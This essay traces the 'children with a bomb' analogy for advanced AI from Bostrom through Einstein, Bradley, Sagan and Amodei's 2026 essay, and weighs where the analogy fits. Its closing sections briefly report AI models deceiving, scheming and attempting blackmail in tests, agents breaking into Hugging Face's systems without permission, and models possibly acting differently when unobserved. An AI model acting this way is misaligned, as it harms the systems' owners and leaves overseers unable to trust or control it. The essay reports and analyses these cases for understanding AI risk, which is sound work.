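# Children with a Bomb: Analogies That Compare Advanced AI to a Dangerous Object in Unsafe Hands

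## What does the analogy of children with a bomb say about AI?

Writers who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to a dangerous object in the hands of people unfit to hold it. The best-known comparison comes from the last pages of *Superintelligence* (2014), where Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, likened humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The image of powerful tools in immature hands is older than his book, and in 2026 Bostrom compared building AI to risky surgery instead. People still quote the 2014 passage. *Urgent*, an August 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, opened with it.

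In Bostrom's analogy, people are like children with a bomb because the power of advanced AI far exceeds the maturity of their behaviour. They are not ready for it and will not be ready for a long time. They cannot tell when it will go off, though a child who held it to one ear would hear "a faint ticking sound". A single child should put the bomb down, leave the room and find an adult. But there are many children, each with "an independent trigger mechanism", so the chance that all of them will show good sense is close to nil. One of them will press the button out of curiosity. Running away would not help, because the blast would reach everywhere, and there is no adult to call.

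He thinks excitement would be the wrong response and fear a better one, but he ends by recommending "a bitter determination to be as competent as we can", and compares the situation to an exam that will either fulfil people's hopes or destroy them. Unlike the bomb, the exam offers a chance of benefit, since a student who passes is better off.

### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion and existential risk

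The passage relies on three ideas that the book has explained by then.

Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field of thought. In a later interview with Coda Story, Bostrom included scientific creativity, common sense and general wisdom among those fields. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing the book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), used Einstein to illustrate three ways such a system could be superior. Its mind could be better in quality, as Einstein's was better than most. It could work like a whole team of Einsteins. Or it could think fast enough to arrive at general relativity in an hour, instead of the decade Einstein needed.

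An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a paragraph that both Bostrom and Koch quote. Good reasoned that if a machine far outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, it would also outdo people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first machine of this kind would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom notes that by 1970 Good was writing about the risks and calling for an association to deal with them.

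Bostrom gave the idea a simple mathematical form, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarises. The growth of a system's intelligence depends on a ratio:

rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first, human developers supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system itself supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If the difficulty does not rise as fast as the effort, the system improves at an increasing rate.

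Sceptics questioned that "if", and Brundage collected several of their objections from 2014 and 2015. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He could not see how one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and the speed of its progress. Bengio suspected that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity. All three were objecting to the idea that the blast would be sudden. Someone could accept all their objections and still think AI is dangerous and its makers immature.

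An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, describes the second kind as a disaster so great that humanity cannot recover. A war that killed a hundred million people would not meet the definition of existential risk if the survivors could rebuild. The blast in Bostrom's analogy does meet it, because nobody is left outside the blast to rebuild.

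### The parts of the comparison

An analogy is a comparison that applies the relations in a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. This definition includes metaphors and similes. The source is the familiar case (a child with a bomb), and the target is the case the writer wants to explain (people developing AI). The mapping lists which part of the source stands for which part of the target.

In the analogy, AI researchers relate to their technology roughly as a child relates to a bomb, in that they are able to set it off but unable to handle it. The two cases need to share this relationship, not the particular traits of children or bombs. Writing out the comparison makes clear how much of it Bostrom supplies and how much he leaves to his readers.

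| In the picture | In the world | Does Bostrom spell out the match? |
|---|---|---|
| The small children | Humanity | Yes |
| The bomb's power | The power of superintelligence | Yes |
| The detonation | An intelligence explosion | Yes |
| The reach of the blast | No place on Earth or beyond it is safe | Yes |
| The ticking | Signs that the explosion is coming | No |
| The separate triggers | Groups that could each start the explosion | No |
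| Putting the bomb down | Ceasing to work towards superintelligence | No |
| The adult | Someone wiser, with the authority to take over | No |

He is explicit about what makes the situation frightening. The analogy leaves out what a reader would need to know to act on it: what a trigger is, what putting the bomb down would involve, and who could serve as the adult. The rest of the book fills in some of these details.

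An example a page before the bomb analogy helps explain the charge of immaturity. Bostrom imagines a project that has spent millions of dollars and years of work on a prototype AI, which has begun to show real progress and might soon make a profit. Then someone finds a reason to think that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. The project's members could scrap their design, or they could find reasons to doubt the discovery. Bostrom would much prefer a developer that could be relied on to scrap the design, but he admits that it is not easy to build institutions willing to do so on the strength of uncertain, speculative reasoning. This charge is more exact than childishness because it concerns people who may be brilliant and well-meaning but have a great deal to lose by stopping.

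The children in the analogy have no adult to help them, and Bostrom notes in an earlier chapter that the world also lacks a "perfectly benevolent, rational, and unified world controller" who could carry out the best plan once somebody had found it. Advice about AI has to go through politics, where people ignore it, misunderstand it or distort it for their own purposes.

Bostrom is more cautious about timing than the ticking bomb suggests. He writes in the preface that he is not arguing that a big breakthrough is near, or that anyone can predict the date with precision, and right after the bomb passage he adds that the explosion might be many decades away. Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, gave an opposing view alongside her summary of the last chapter in *Superintelligence 29*. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had said that he did not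 work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years off, and he saw no productive way to begin. One participant replied that overpopulation on Mars would give clear warning, whereas the moment when work on AI safety becomes possible might go unnoticed, and might come too late to do anything.

The ticking is also hard to reconcile with the triggers. A ticking bomb goes off whether or not anyone touches it, while a bomb with a trigger goes off only if someone presses it. The timer implies that superintelligence is coming whatever people decide, and the trigger implies that it arrives only through someone's choice. Most of what Bostrom goes on to write depends on the trigger, because the children's good sense would make no difference if the bomb were on a timer.

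He thinks a lone child would be right to put the bomb down, but he does not expect a large group of children to manage it. For that reason, the practical proposals in his last chapter do not include a general halt. He recommends research into the strategic situation, a network of well-informed donors and researchers, technical work on safety, and a public commitment to safety from people who build AI.

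### Explaining, arguing and moving people to act

A writer can use an analogy to explain an idea, to argue for a conclusion or to move people to act. Each use has a different standard for success, and *Superintelligence* contains examples of all three uses.

The book opens with a fable. A flock of sparrows decides that an owl would be a great help with building nests and keeping watch for the cat. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls before bringing one home, but the others find this too difficult and fly off to look for an egg. The two or three who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. The fable explains what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do, and why it matters whether people solve it before building one. It gives no evidence that superintelligence is coming, but an explanation of the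 problem doesn't need to.

A few pages later Bostrom makes an argument that depends on an analogy. He writes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would likewise depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. If humans gained their power over gorillas through greater intelligence, that is some reason to expect such a machine to gain similar power over humans, and a critic can attack the argument by showing that it would not. Bostrom himself notes one difference, which is that humans get to build the machine.

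The bomb passage serves mainly to stir readers' emotions. Bostrom has already made the case for danger, and here he tells readers which feelings suit their situation. The passage seems to affect some of them. Koch, in his *Scientific American* review, recommends the opening and closing chapters for their metaphors and says readers will come away "unsettled, if not downright frightened", though one reviewer's impression is weak evidence of how others react.

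The case that advanced AI is dangerous can be made without the bomb analogy, as in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The map concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Its premises include that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth under its control, that high intelligence does not settle what a system's final goals are, and that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Finding the bomb comparison silly or gripping is not a reason to reject or accept this argument. Bostrom's comparison of people to children adds a claim about people to the argument's premises about the machine.

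He has misgivings about persuasion that bypasses reasons. About twenty pages before the bomb analogy, he discusses what he calls second-guessing arguments, whose users treat the public as irrational and play on its biases to get a better response than an honest case would produce. He sees a moral case for avoiding them, because he thinks their widespread use would destroy candour. A vivid image at the end of a long argument is not a second-guessing argument, but the two are harder to tell apart when people repeat the image without the argument.

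### An unfit holder and weak collective control

Three elements recur in these analogies. The first is a hazard. The second is an unfit holder, a person or group without the maturity, skill or understanding to handle the hazard. The third is weak collective control, which means that several parties can each cause a shared harm and no one can bind them all. The last two are separate problems, although a writer who mentions an unfit holder often seems to have covered both.

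When a child is alone in a kitchen with a box of matches, the danger comes entirely from who is holding them. An adult can end the danger either by taking the matches away or by teaching the child to use them safely, and no other child has to agree.

If several hundred adults camp in a dry forest and all of them have matches, one careless moment by any of them can burn the forest down, however careful the others are. This is true even if they all know how fires start and mean well. Lessons in fire safety would lower the risk but not remove it. The campers lack a ranger who can ban fires for everyone and enforce the ban. Such a ranger would make the forest safer even if no camper became wiser.

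Bostrom's children have both problems, so the adult in his picture would have to be wise enough to handle the bomb and strong enough to take away every trigger. Other writers treat the two problems separately. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that the people with most power over the development of superintelligence, such as politicians and the heads of AI companies, should be responsible, competent and accountable. It lists better tools for collective decisions and for making deals separately. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close to describing weak collective control, but without the children. Its central claim, as quoted in *Book review*, is that if any company or group anywhere on the planet builds a superintelligence with something like present techniques and present understanding, everyone will die. On that view, nobody can yet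 be trusted with superintelligence, however responsibly they behave, because the necessary knowledge does not exist.

People who quote Bostrom's passage also tend to leave out the many triggers. Khatchadourian introduces the book with only the small children and the ticking. The epigraph to *Urgent* ends at the immaturity of human conduct. Grace's one-sentence summary in *Superintelligence 29* does keep the large group of children holding triggers. The shorter version describes a single bomb and a childish species, which suggests that the remedy is wiser developers. In the full passage, wiser developers are not enough, because one child who has not grown up can still press the button.

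## Where did the picture of powerful tools in immature hands come from?

Most of Bostrom's analogy was familiar decades before his book, usually from discussions of war, genetic engineering or life on other planets. In an early version, a criminal held the dangerous tool. Later writers made the holder an infant or an adolescent, and their advice changed with the holder's age. They seldom credited one another, so similar phrasing does not prove borrowing.

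### From a criminal to an infant

During the First World War, Einstein (1917) compared technological progress, and civilization with it, to "an axe in the hand of a pathological criminal". He was writing to his friend Heinrich Zangger, a doctor in Zurich, and much of the letter is about money, food parcels and his colleagues' enthusiasm for general relativity. He also asks how an age that loves culture can be "so dreadfully amoral", and wonders whether it would be good for the world if Europe wrecked itself completely. Before signing off, he asks Zangger not to be angry at his "wild ranting".

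In Einstein's letter, the axe comparison is a judgement on Europe at war, and in the next sentence he hopes that the Chinese will outlast the Europeans. People often quote the comparison on its own, as a judgement on technology in general. An axe is useful to a carpenter, so the problem is the holder, who is sick or wicked and knows what an axe does. Teaching him more about axes would not help, and nobody expects him to grow out of it. The damage is also limited, because an axe can hurt only the people near it.

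By 1948 the atomic bomb had removed that limit. Bradley (1948), in *Armistice Day Address*, also gave the holder a different defect, immaturity. Omar Bradley, Chief of Staff of the US Army, was speaking to the Boston Chamber of Commerce during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. "Ours is a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants," he said, arguing that scientific knowledge had outstripped people's capacity to control it. An infant is undeveloped rather than wicked, and can still develop. Bradley added that modern war destroys the victor along with the vanquished, which means the weapon also endangers its holder.

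A few sentences before he mentioned infants, Bradley warned that humanity might find itself trapped by "its moral adolescents". Those adolescents are a dangerous part of humanity, whereas the infants seem to be everyone.

He defended the enlargement of American air, naval and ground forces, and he was not telling his own country to put the bomb down. He also praised the American offer, which had already failed, to give the secret of the bomb to the United Nations on condition of worldwide inspection. To people who valued secrecy and "medieval sovereignty" above a system of atomic control, he answered that giving up both would be a small sacrifice for peace. Inspectors with access to every country would have been something like the adult whom the children in Bostrom's analogy cannot find.

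Three weeks later a columnist in The Spectator (1948) quoted the passage and remarked that people had said something like it before, "perhaps rather often before", though not with the same authority. In the columnist's version, Bradley complains of "too many men of science", but the published speech has only "many". The extra "too" changes his complaint from a lack of conscience to an excess of science.

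The columnist then asked, "But then what?" Bradley's answer was democracy, and others might say Christianity, but neither answer included a way to turn totalitarians into democrats or Christians. The same question applies to every later version of the image, because calling people immature leaves open how they are to mature and what to do about those who refuse.

### Wiener and the machine that obeys

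Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), brought two older stories into the discussion of computers in his 1960 *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is out. He knows the spell that starts the broom but has forgotten the one that stops it, and the house floods until the master comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a dried paw grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. The next day he learns that his son has died in the machinery at work, and that the firm will pay the family £200.

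The apprentice resembles one of Bostrom's children. He is young, curious and unable to control what he has started, but he is luckier than they are because an adult returns. Wiener, though, was concerned about the broom, which does exactly what the apprentice asked and keeps doing it. The monkey's paw story more clearly separates the worry about immature users from the worry about tools that follow instructions literally. The man who makes the wish is an adult who wants something modest, and his maturity does not protect him. He needed to state his wish more exactly, or to be able to take it back.

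Wiener's warning to engineers was similar. If people start a machine that they cannot interrupt in time, they should be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. This is close to what Bostrom calls the control problem, the subject of his fable about the sparrows and the owl. The warning has much less to do with the bomb, which has no instructions to take literally.

### Humanity as an adolescent

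The astronomer Carl Sagan described humanity's immaturity as a stage it could outgrow. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, published in *Smithsonian* magazine in May 1978, he argued for listening for radio signals from other civilizations. One of his reasons was that a message, even before anyone decoded it, would show that it is possible to survive what he called "technological adolescence". A society only a little more backward than ours would have no radio astronomy, so any message that reached us would probably come from a society far ahead of us, which would have lived through the dangers that humanity now faces. The message might also contain advice on how to survive them.

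Sagan's image of adolescence suggested that the danger might pass, which the criminal's axe and the infants' bomb had not. He imagined older civilizations that had survived their own adolescence. They are the closest thing to adults in his article, but they live too far away to take dangerous tools from anyone. If the galaxy held a million technical civilizations, which he admitted was little better than a guess, the nearest would be about 300 light years away on average, and a question and its answer would take 600 years.

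Others in his field also talked this way. Dixon and Kraus, editors of the magazine *Cosmic Search*, which reprinted his article, wrote that humanity was "still in our cradle" and yet "adolescent enough to look beyond" it. He and the editors were using these ages figuratively.

The least supported part of the comparison is its comforting suggestion that civilizations usually outgrow their recklessness. Parents of a reckless teenager have seen many examples of teenagers growing up, so they know that nearly all of them survive. But as Sagan pointed out, our own civilization is the only example we have, and we don't know its future. A single message from another civilization would show that survival is possible, but not that it is common, since civilizations that destroyed themselves early would not be transmitting. If a thorough search found no messages, Sagan thought the most likely explanation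 would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters.

### The father's gun and the medieval institutions

In the film *Jurassic Park* (1993), the mathematician Ian Malcolm gives a reason why clever adults might behave like children. In the screenplay, reproduced on the Jurassic Park Wiki, he tells John Hammond, who has bred living dinosaurs for a theme park, that Hammond wields genetic power "like a kid who's found his dad's gun". Malcolm says Hammond's scientists needed no discipline to get this power, since they read what others had done and took the next step. Because they had not earned the knowledge, he argues, they took no responsibility for it and were selling it on a plastic lunch box before they knew what they had.

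On this account, immaturity comes from acquiring a power faster than the habits needed to handle it, regardless of age or intelligence. As it stands, the argument is too broad, since all scientists build on work they did not do, and most of them are not immature in this sense. Malcolm's point about haste is stronger. Hammond asks how anyone could stand "in the light of discovery and not act", and says nobody would object if he had bred a flock of condors, which are close to extinction.

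In the version where the dangerous object is a father's gun, there is an adult who owns it and has been careless with it. Locking the gun in a drawer would have kept the boy safe, even if he was no wiser.

The biologist E. O. Wilson distinguished the immaturity of people from that of their institutions. Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* describes a public conversation at Harvard in September 2009, in which the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson replied, "Yes, if we are honest and smart." People tend to leave out this answer when they repeat what he said afterward. He described the real problem of humanity as a combination of "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", which he called terrifically dangerous.

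Wilson's three layers change at very different speeds. Nobody can expect Stone Age emotions to evolve within a century, but people made their institutions and can remake them. If that is right, a society might handle a dangerous technology better without its members becoming more mature, just as a locked drawer can stop a boy of any temperament. Wilson did not draw this conclusion himself. He told the audience that people first needed to understand themselves, by answering rationally the old questions of where they come from, who they are and where they are going.

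### From "put it down" to "survive until maturity"

After Bostrom's book appeared, two Oxford philosophers introduced the comparison of humanity to an adolescent into writing on existential risk. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes an adolescent whose strength has grown faster than its wisdom and self-control. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describes an imprudent teenager whose choices can shape the rest of their life. Both think humanity's future could be far longer than its past, so the comparison conveys how much humanity could lose as well as how immature it is, just as a teenager who dies in a car crash loses more years than a pensioner who dies the same way.

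Bostrom's children have no hope of becoming mature enough to handle their bomb, so each of them should put it down. An adolescent's new strength is part of him, so he cannot hand it to anyone. He does not need to, because his judgement is still improving, but he does need to avoid doing anything irreversible until it catches up. Ord's proposals follow this pattern. He wants humanity first to reach what he calls existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low, and then to take a long time deciding what to do with its future. On this advice, people could delay a dangerous technology without renouncing it for ever.

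The advice assumes that maturity will come. A teenager's brain keeps developing whatever he does, and he has adults around him who were once teenagers. Civilization has no such process. A teenager can also learn from a bad mistake, but civilization couldn't learn from one that caused human extinction.

People also can't choose whether to go through adolescence, so describing AI as a stage of growing up makes its arrival seem natural, even though companies are choosing to build it. The bomb analogy reflects that choice by including triggers.

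Picturing humanity as an adolescent also no longer shows it as many separate people. An adolescent has a single will and becomes safer as he becomes wiser, so the picture leaves out the problem of weak collective control.

### Amodei's essay of January 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a long essay called *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer has detected a signal from an alien civilization, and a panel considering her as humanity's representative asks which single question she would put to the aliens. She would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves.

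Amodei writes that he keeps thinking about the scene and wishes he had the aliens' answer. In a piece about the film for the Planetary Society, Dreier (2022) says Sagan hoped for a cosmos full of life that had survived its adolescence and longed to help humanity grow. In Amodei's essay, humanity has to grow up without such help.

Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and he doubts whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it". He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could be one or two years away, though perhaps much further.

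He questions the maturity of systems, so his complaint is closer to Wilson's medieval institutions than to Bradley's infants. He attributes their immaturity to incentives. AI promises trillions of dollars a year and great military advantage, and he calls this "the trap" because so large a prize makes it hard for civilization to impose any restraint at all. Even if sensible people ran every company and ministry, they could still fail under these conditions. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes, he ranks AI companies, his own industry, as a risk just after authoritarian governments.

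Amodei's essay is a warning, but in it he also criticizes some other people's warnings. He uses "doomerism" to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and provoked a backlash. He writes that by 2026 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving political decisions, even though the danger had come closer.

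Amodei also rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. Some pessimists reason that training an AI on many different tasks must teach it to do so, because power helps with nearly every task. He replies that they mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. In his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. He accepts the weaker claim that AI models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours could be both persistent and destructive. He considers this a serious risk, but he thinks the odds of overcoming it are good.

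Amodei wants companies to take voluntary measures and governments to pass rules that are as simple and light as the job allows. He favours restraint because rules coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right, can destroy economic value, and often backfire when a technology is changing fast. He admits in a footnote that Anthropic's own voluntary rules repeatedly proved too rigid. Quartz lists his main proposals as transparency laws, mandatory disclosures about how models behave, and controls on chip exports. Amodei sees a decent chance that much stronger action will become necessary, but only once there is better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

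A policy of waiting for clear signs of danger fails in the case that matters most, when the first clear sign is a disaster that nobody can reverse. Amodei is betting that lesser warnings will come first. He cites some, saying that AI models have already deceived people, schemed and attempted blackmail in tests, but he does not say how much more of this would be enough.

Amodei rejects "put it down". In a footnote, he discusses an essay from about 25 years earlier in which the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up whole areas of technology. Amodei admires the essay but finds it too pessimistic. He calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back,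 authoritarian states would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them.

Instead he proposes to deny those states advanced chips for a few years, and to let the democracies use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. This turns "survive until maturity" into a policy. It works only if the democracies take that care instead of using their lead to go faster. He relies on a common legal framework to restrain the race between companies, and concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected even the mild measures that Anthropic has proposed.

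The essay's framing does not quite match its argument. It begins and ends with one species taking a test, whose result depends on that species' character and determination. But its case against stopping describes several companies and states that cannot bind one another, like Bostrom's children with their separate triggers. It is also awkward that Amodei calls the passage to powerful AI "inevitable" when he objects that believing in certain doom helps bring it about. Others have less reason to try to stop when the head of a leading AI company says that nobody can.

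### How the press received it

Axios, which had an advance copy, ran long extracts on the day of publication with little criticism and presented the essay as a warning to the world. Others soon pointed out who had written it.

The next day, in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) observed that Amodei had warned of the same dangers for years but now used starker language and, in places, shorter timelines. Kahn called the essay in part a "novella-length marketing message", because Anthropic's safety measures also make its models more reliable, and businesses pay for reliability. He did not think this made Amodei insincere. He thought the remedies for economic disruption were newer, among them progressive taxation, a duty on the rich to help, and a commitment by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 per cent of their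 wealth.

A sharper article in Quartz accepted that the incentives around AI make "adults rare and accelerants plentiful" and that Amodei was right to speak of a trap, but added that he was "standing in it, collecting revenue". Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI* put the objection most plainly, arguing that if humanity may not be mature enough for AI, a company could decline to build it or sell it to the public. The writer thinks that continuing to do so undermines the warning.

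Amodei could be right about the danger even if he has a commercial motive or is wrong to take part. The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. His answer, which Gizmodo's article leaves out, is that others would build the technology anyway. That supports the claim that Anthropic's withdrawal would not stop AI, but showing that its participation makes the outcome safer would take separate evidence, such as rivals copying its precautions. Every other developer can give the same answer, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

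## Which parts of the analogy fit AI, and which do not?

The two things compared in an analogy always differ in many ways, but most of the differences don't weaken the analogy. For example, a bomb has weight and a metal casing and an AI model has neither, but nobody rejects Bostrom's analogy on those grounds. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to work out how to tell which differences matter.

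### How to judge an analogy

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, compared the source and target of an analogy in a table with one row for each feature. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces the simplest example from her 1966 book, in which somebody wonders whether there are people on the moon. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, such as the spherical shape of both Earth and the moon. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as Earth's atmosphere, which the moon lacks. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share, such as having people. An argument from analogy tries to settle one of these open features by appealing to the known similarities.

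The moon has no air and people need to breathe, so the argument ought to fail however many other features the moon shares with Earth. Hesse's rules allow for this because they require causal connections between the features within each case and rule out any analogy with a known difference in an essential feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of scientists who used the flow of fluids as a guide to how heat moves, then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Under Hesse's rule, the analogy failed at that point because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

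In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner concluded that people interpret an analogy by carrying over the relations between things and dropping the things' own properties. People find it helpful to compare a battery to a reservoir, even though the two differ in size, shape, colour and substance, because both store energy and release it to power something else. Similarly, someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system infers that the electron goes round the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

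People do not carry over every relation either. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit are connected, so a change in one affects the others, whereas the sun's heat plays no part in keeping the planets in orbit. Gentner called this preference for connected relations systematicity. In Bostrom's analogy, the connected system is a short causal chain in which someone who does not understand a device sets it off and nobody can undo the result. AI contains no explosives, but that difference is outside the chain. Showing that AI could cause harm without anyone setting it off would identify a difference in the chain itself.

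An analogy can match more closely and still make a weaker argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is very cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars was more likely to support life, because cold hinders it.

Bartha's own test deals with this problem by examining how the shared features relate to the conclusion. In the source, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the further feature that the writer wants to infer, and the target must have everything that connection depends on. In his example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with the same perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area. A mathematician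 would test this guess by checking whether everything used in the proof for rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions, not by counting the differences between rectangles and boxes.

A difference can therefore defeat one argument without affecting another, even when both use the same comparison. This improves on Hesse's account, which treated some features as essential whatever the argument. But someone still has to decide which features the connection depends on, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for drawing inferences from analogies.

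### Six features of the bomb

Bartha's test begins with the source of the analogy, so we first need to explain why a child with a bomb is in danger. The bomb can kill, the child does not understand it, one careless act is enough to set it off, and there is no second try. The table compares six features of this picture with AI.

| Feature of the source | Does it fit AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The holder's ignorance | Fits | Developers know that AI may be dangerous, but they cannot reliably predict what a new model will do |
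| The unknown moment of harm | Fits | Estimates of when dangerously powerful AI will arrive range from a year or two to many decades |
| The single explosion | Disputed | Progress may be sudden or gradual, and AI may not be a single hazard |
| The bomb's lack of any use | Does not fit | AI does useful work, so giving it up has a cost |
| The bomb's lack of aims | Does not fit | AI agents pursue goals, and can do so in ways that nobody approved |
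| The option to put it down | Disputed | One developer can stop, but the method stays known and others may carry on |

The people who built the first atomic bomb are a useful contrast to the ignorance in the analogy. Before they tested it in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy, and a self-sustaining reaction would burn through the air around the whole planet. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk on the website Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski recounts how physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He attributes their confidence to the laws of nuclear reactions being straightforward and fairly well understood.

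Nobody can do a similar calculation for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance looks like a law of physics, but no one knows how to measure either quantity for a future system. In this respect, AI developers are closer to Bostrom's children than the bomb's designers were. Cegłowski, who thinks the fear of superintelligence is mostly silly, also calls trained AI systems fairly opaque, but he uses this to argue that such a system would find no obvious place in itself to improve.

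The analogy fits AI developers in that they largely do not understand how their technology works. It fits less well in that a small child does not know a bomb is dangerous, while many developers know that AI could be. Amodei has written thousands of words about the dangers of his company's product, and the reason he gives for building it is that others would build it anyway.

With both AI and the bomb, people do not know when harm will come, but this similarity supports very little by itself. People also do not know when the next great novel will appear, and that does not frighten them. An unknown date is frightening only if harm is coming, so this row of the table depends on the next one.

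A bomb goes off all at once, with no smaller failures to learn from. People have long argued about whether AI could improve itself fast enough to cause a disaster that abrupt, and Hanson and Grace doubted that one system would suddenly pull ahead. If they are right, people will see smaller failures first and can correct some of their mistakes, as they did with aircraft and medicines.

The analogy makes the child's choice too easy, because a bomb is useless to a child, who loses nothing by giving it up. The analogy therefore cannot show how much people should sacrifice to avoid the danger.

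The advice to put the bomb down is hard to apply to AI, partly because it assumes that the bomb will stay where the child leaves it. A bomb is a single object, and once somebody has taken it away it is gone. AI consists of methods, computers and trained parameters. A developer can switch off its own model, but people who know the method will still know it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) once others have copied it. The dispute is therefore less about whether one developer could stop than about whether all of them could, and Bostrom described a crowd of children to cast doubt on that.

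### A bomb has no aims

Unlike a bomb, which can go off by accident but cannot act on its own, an AI agent can carry out a task over many steps, choosing each step as it goes and using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. In July 2026, according to OpenAI and the testing organisation METR, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission.

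The word "aims" covers at least two possibilities. An AI system may pursue a goal that someone gave it by means that nobody foresaw or allowed, as Wiener's enchanted broom does, or it may pursue a goal that its developers never meant it to have. An unauthorised break-in is evidence of at least the first possibility and leaves the second open, but it does not show that AI systems have desires or want power for its own sake. Even the first possibility is enough to break the comparison with a bomb, because the broom keeps acting after the apprentice has stopped.

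Sceptics have often doubted that a very intelligent machine would do much. Cegłowski described a brilliant roommate who lay around playing computer games, and argued that high intelligence need not bring a drive to improve oneself or conquer anything. He also imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, where his intelligence would not help. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would be similarly limited, because it would have no body and would have to talk people into doing what it wanted.

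The roommate analogy is still a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically leads to ambition. But developers now build agents to pursue goals, so the behaviour does not have to arise by itself. The cat analogy holds up less well now, because much of the world runs on computers, and an agent with network access can act on them directly, without having a body or persuading anyone.

This difference changes where the danger comes from. In Bostrom's analogy, every disaster starts with a child pressing a trigger, so the bomb would be safe if all the children became sensible. With an agent, a sensible person can give a sensible instruction and still get a harmful result, because the system chooses steps that the person did not. Bradley's infants and Amodei's adolescent civilization could both grow up and still need to solve the control problem.

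Storage is also different. Someone who locks a bomb in a cupboard has to worry about thieves, but someone who holds a capable AI agent also has to worry about whether it will keep to the limits set for it. Testing is less reliable too. Amodei reports that AI models have deceived people in tests, so developers, unlike an engineer checking a detonator, have to ask whether a model works differently when nobody is checking.

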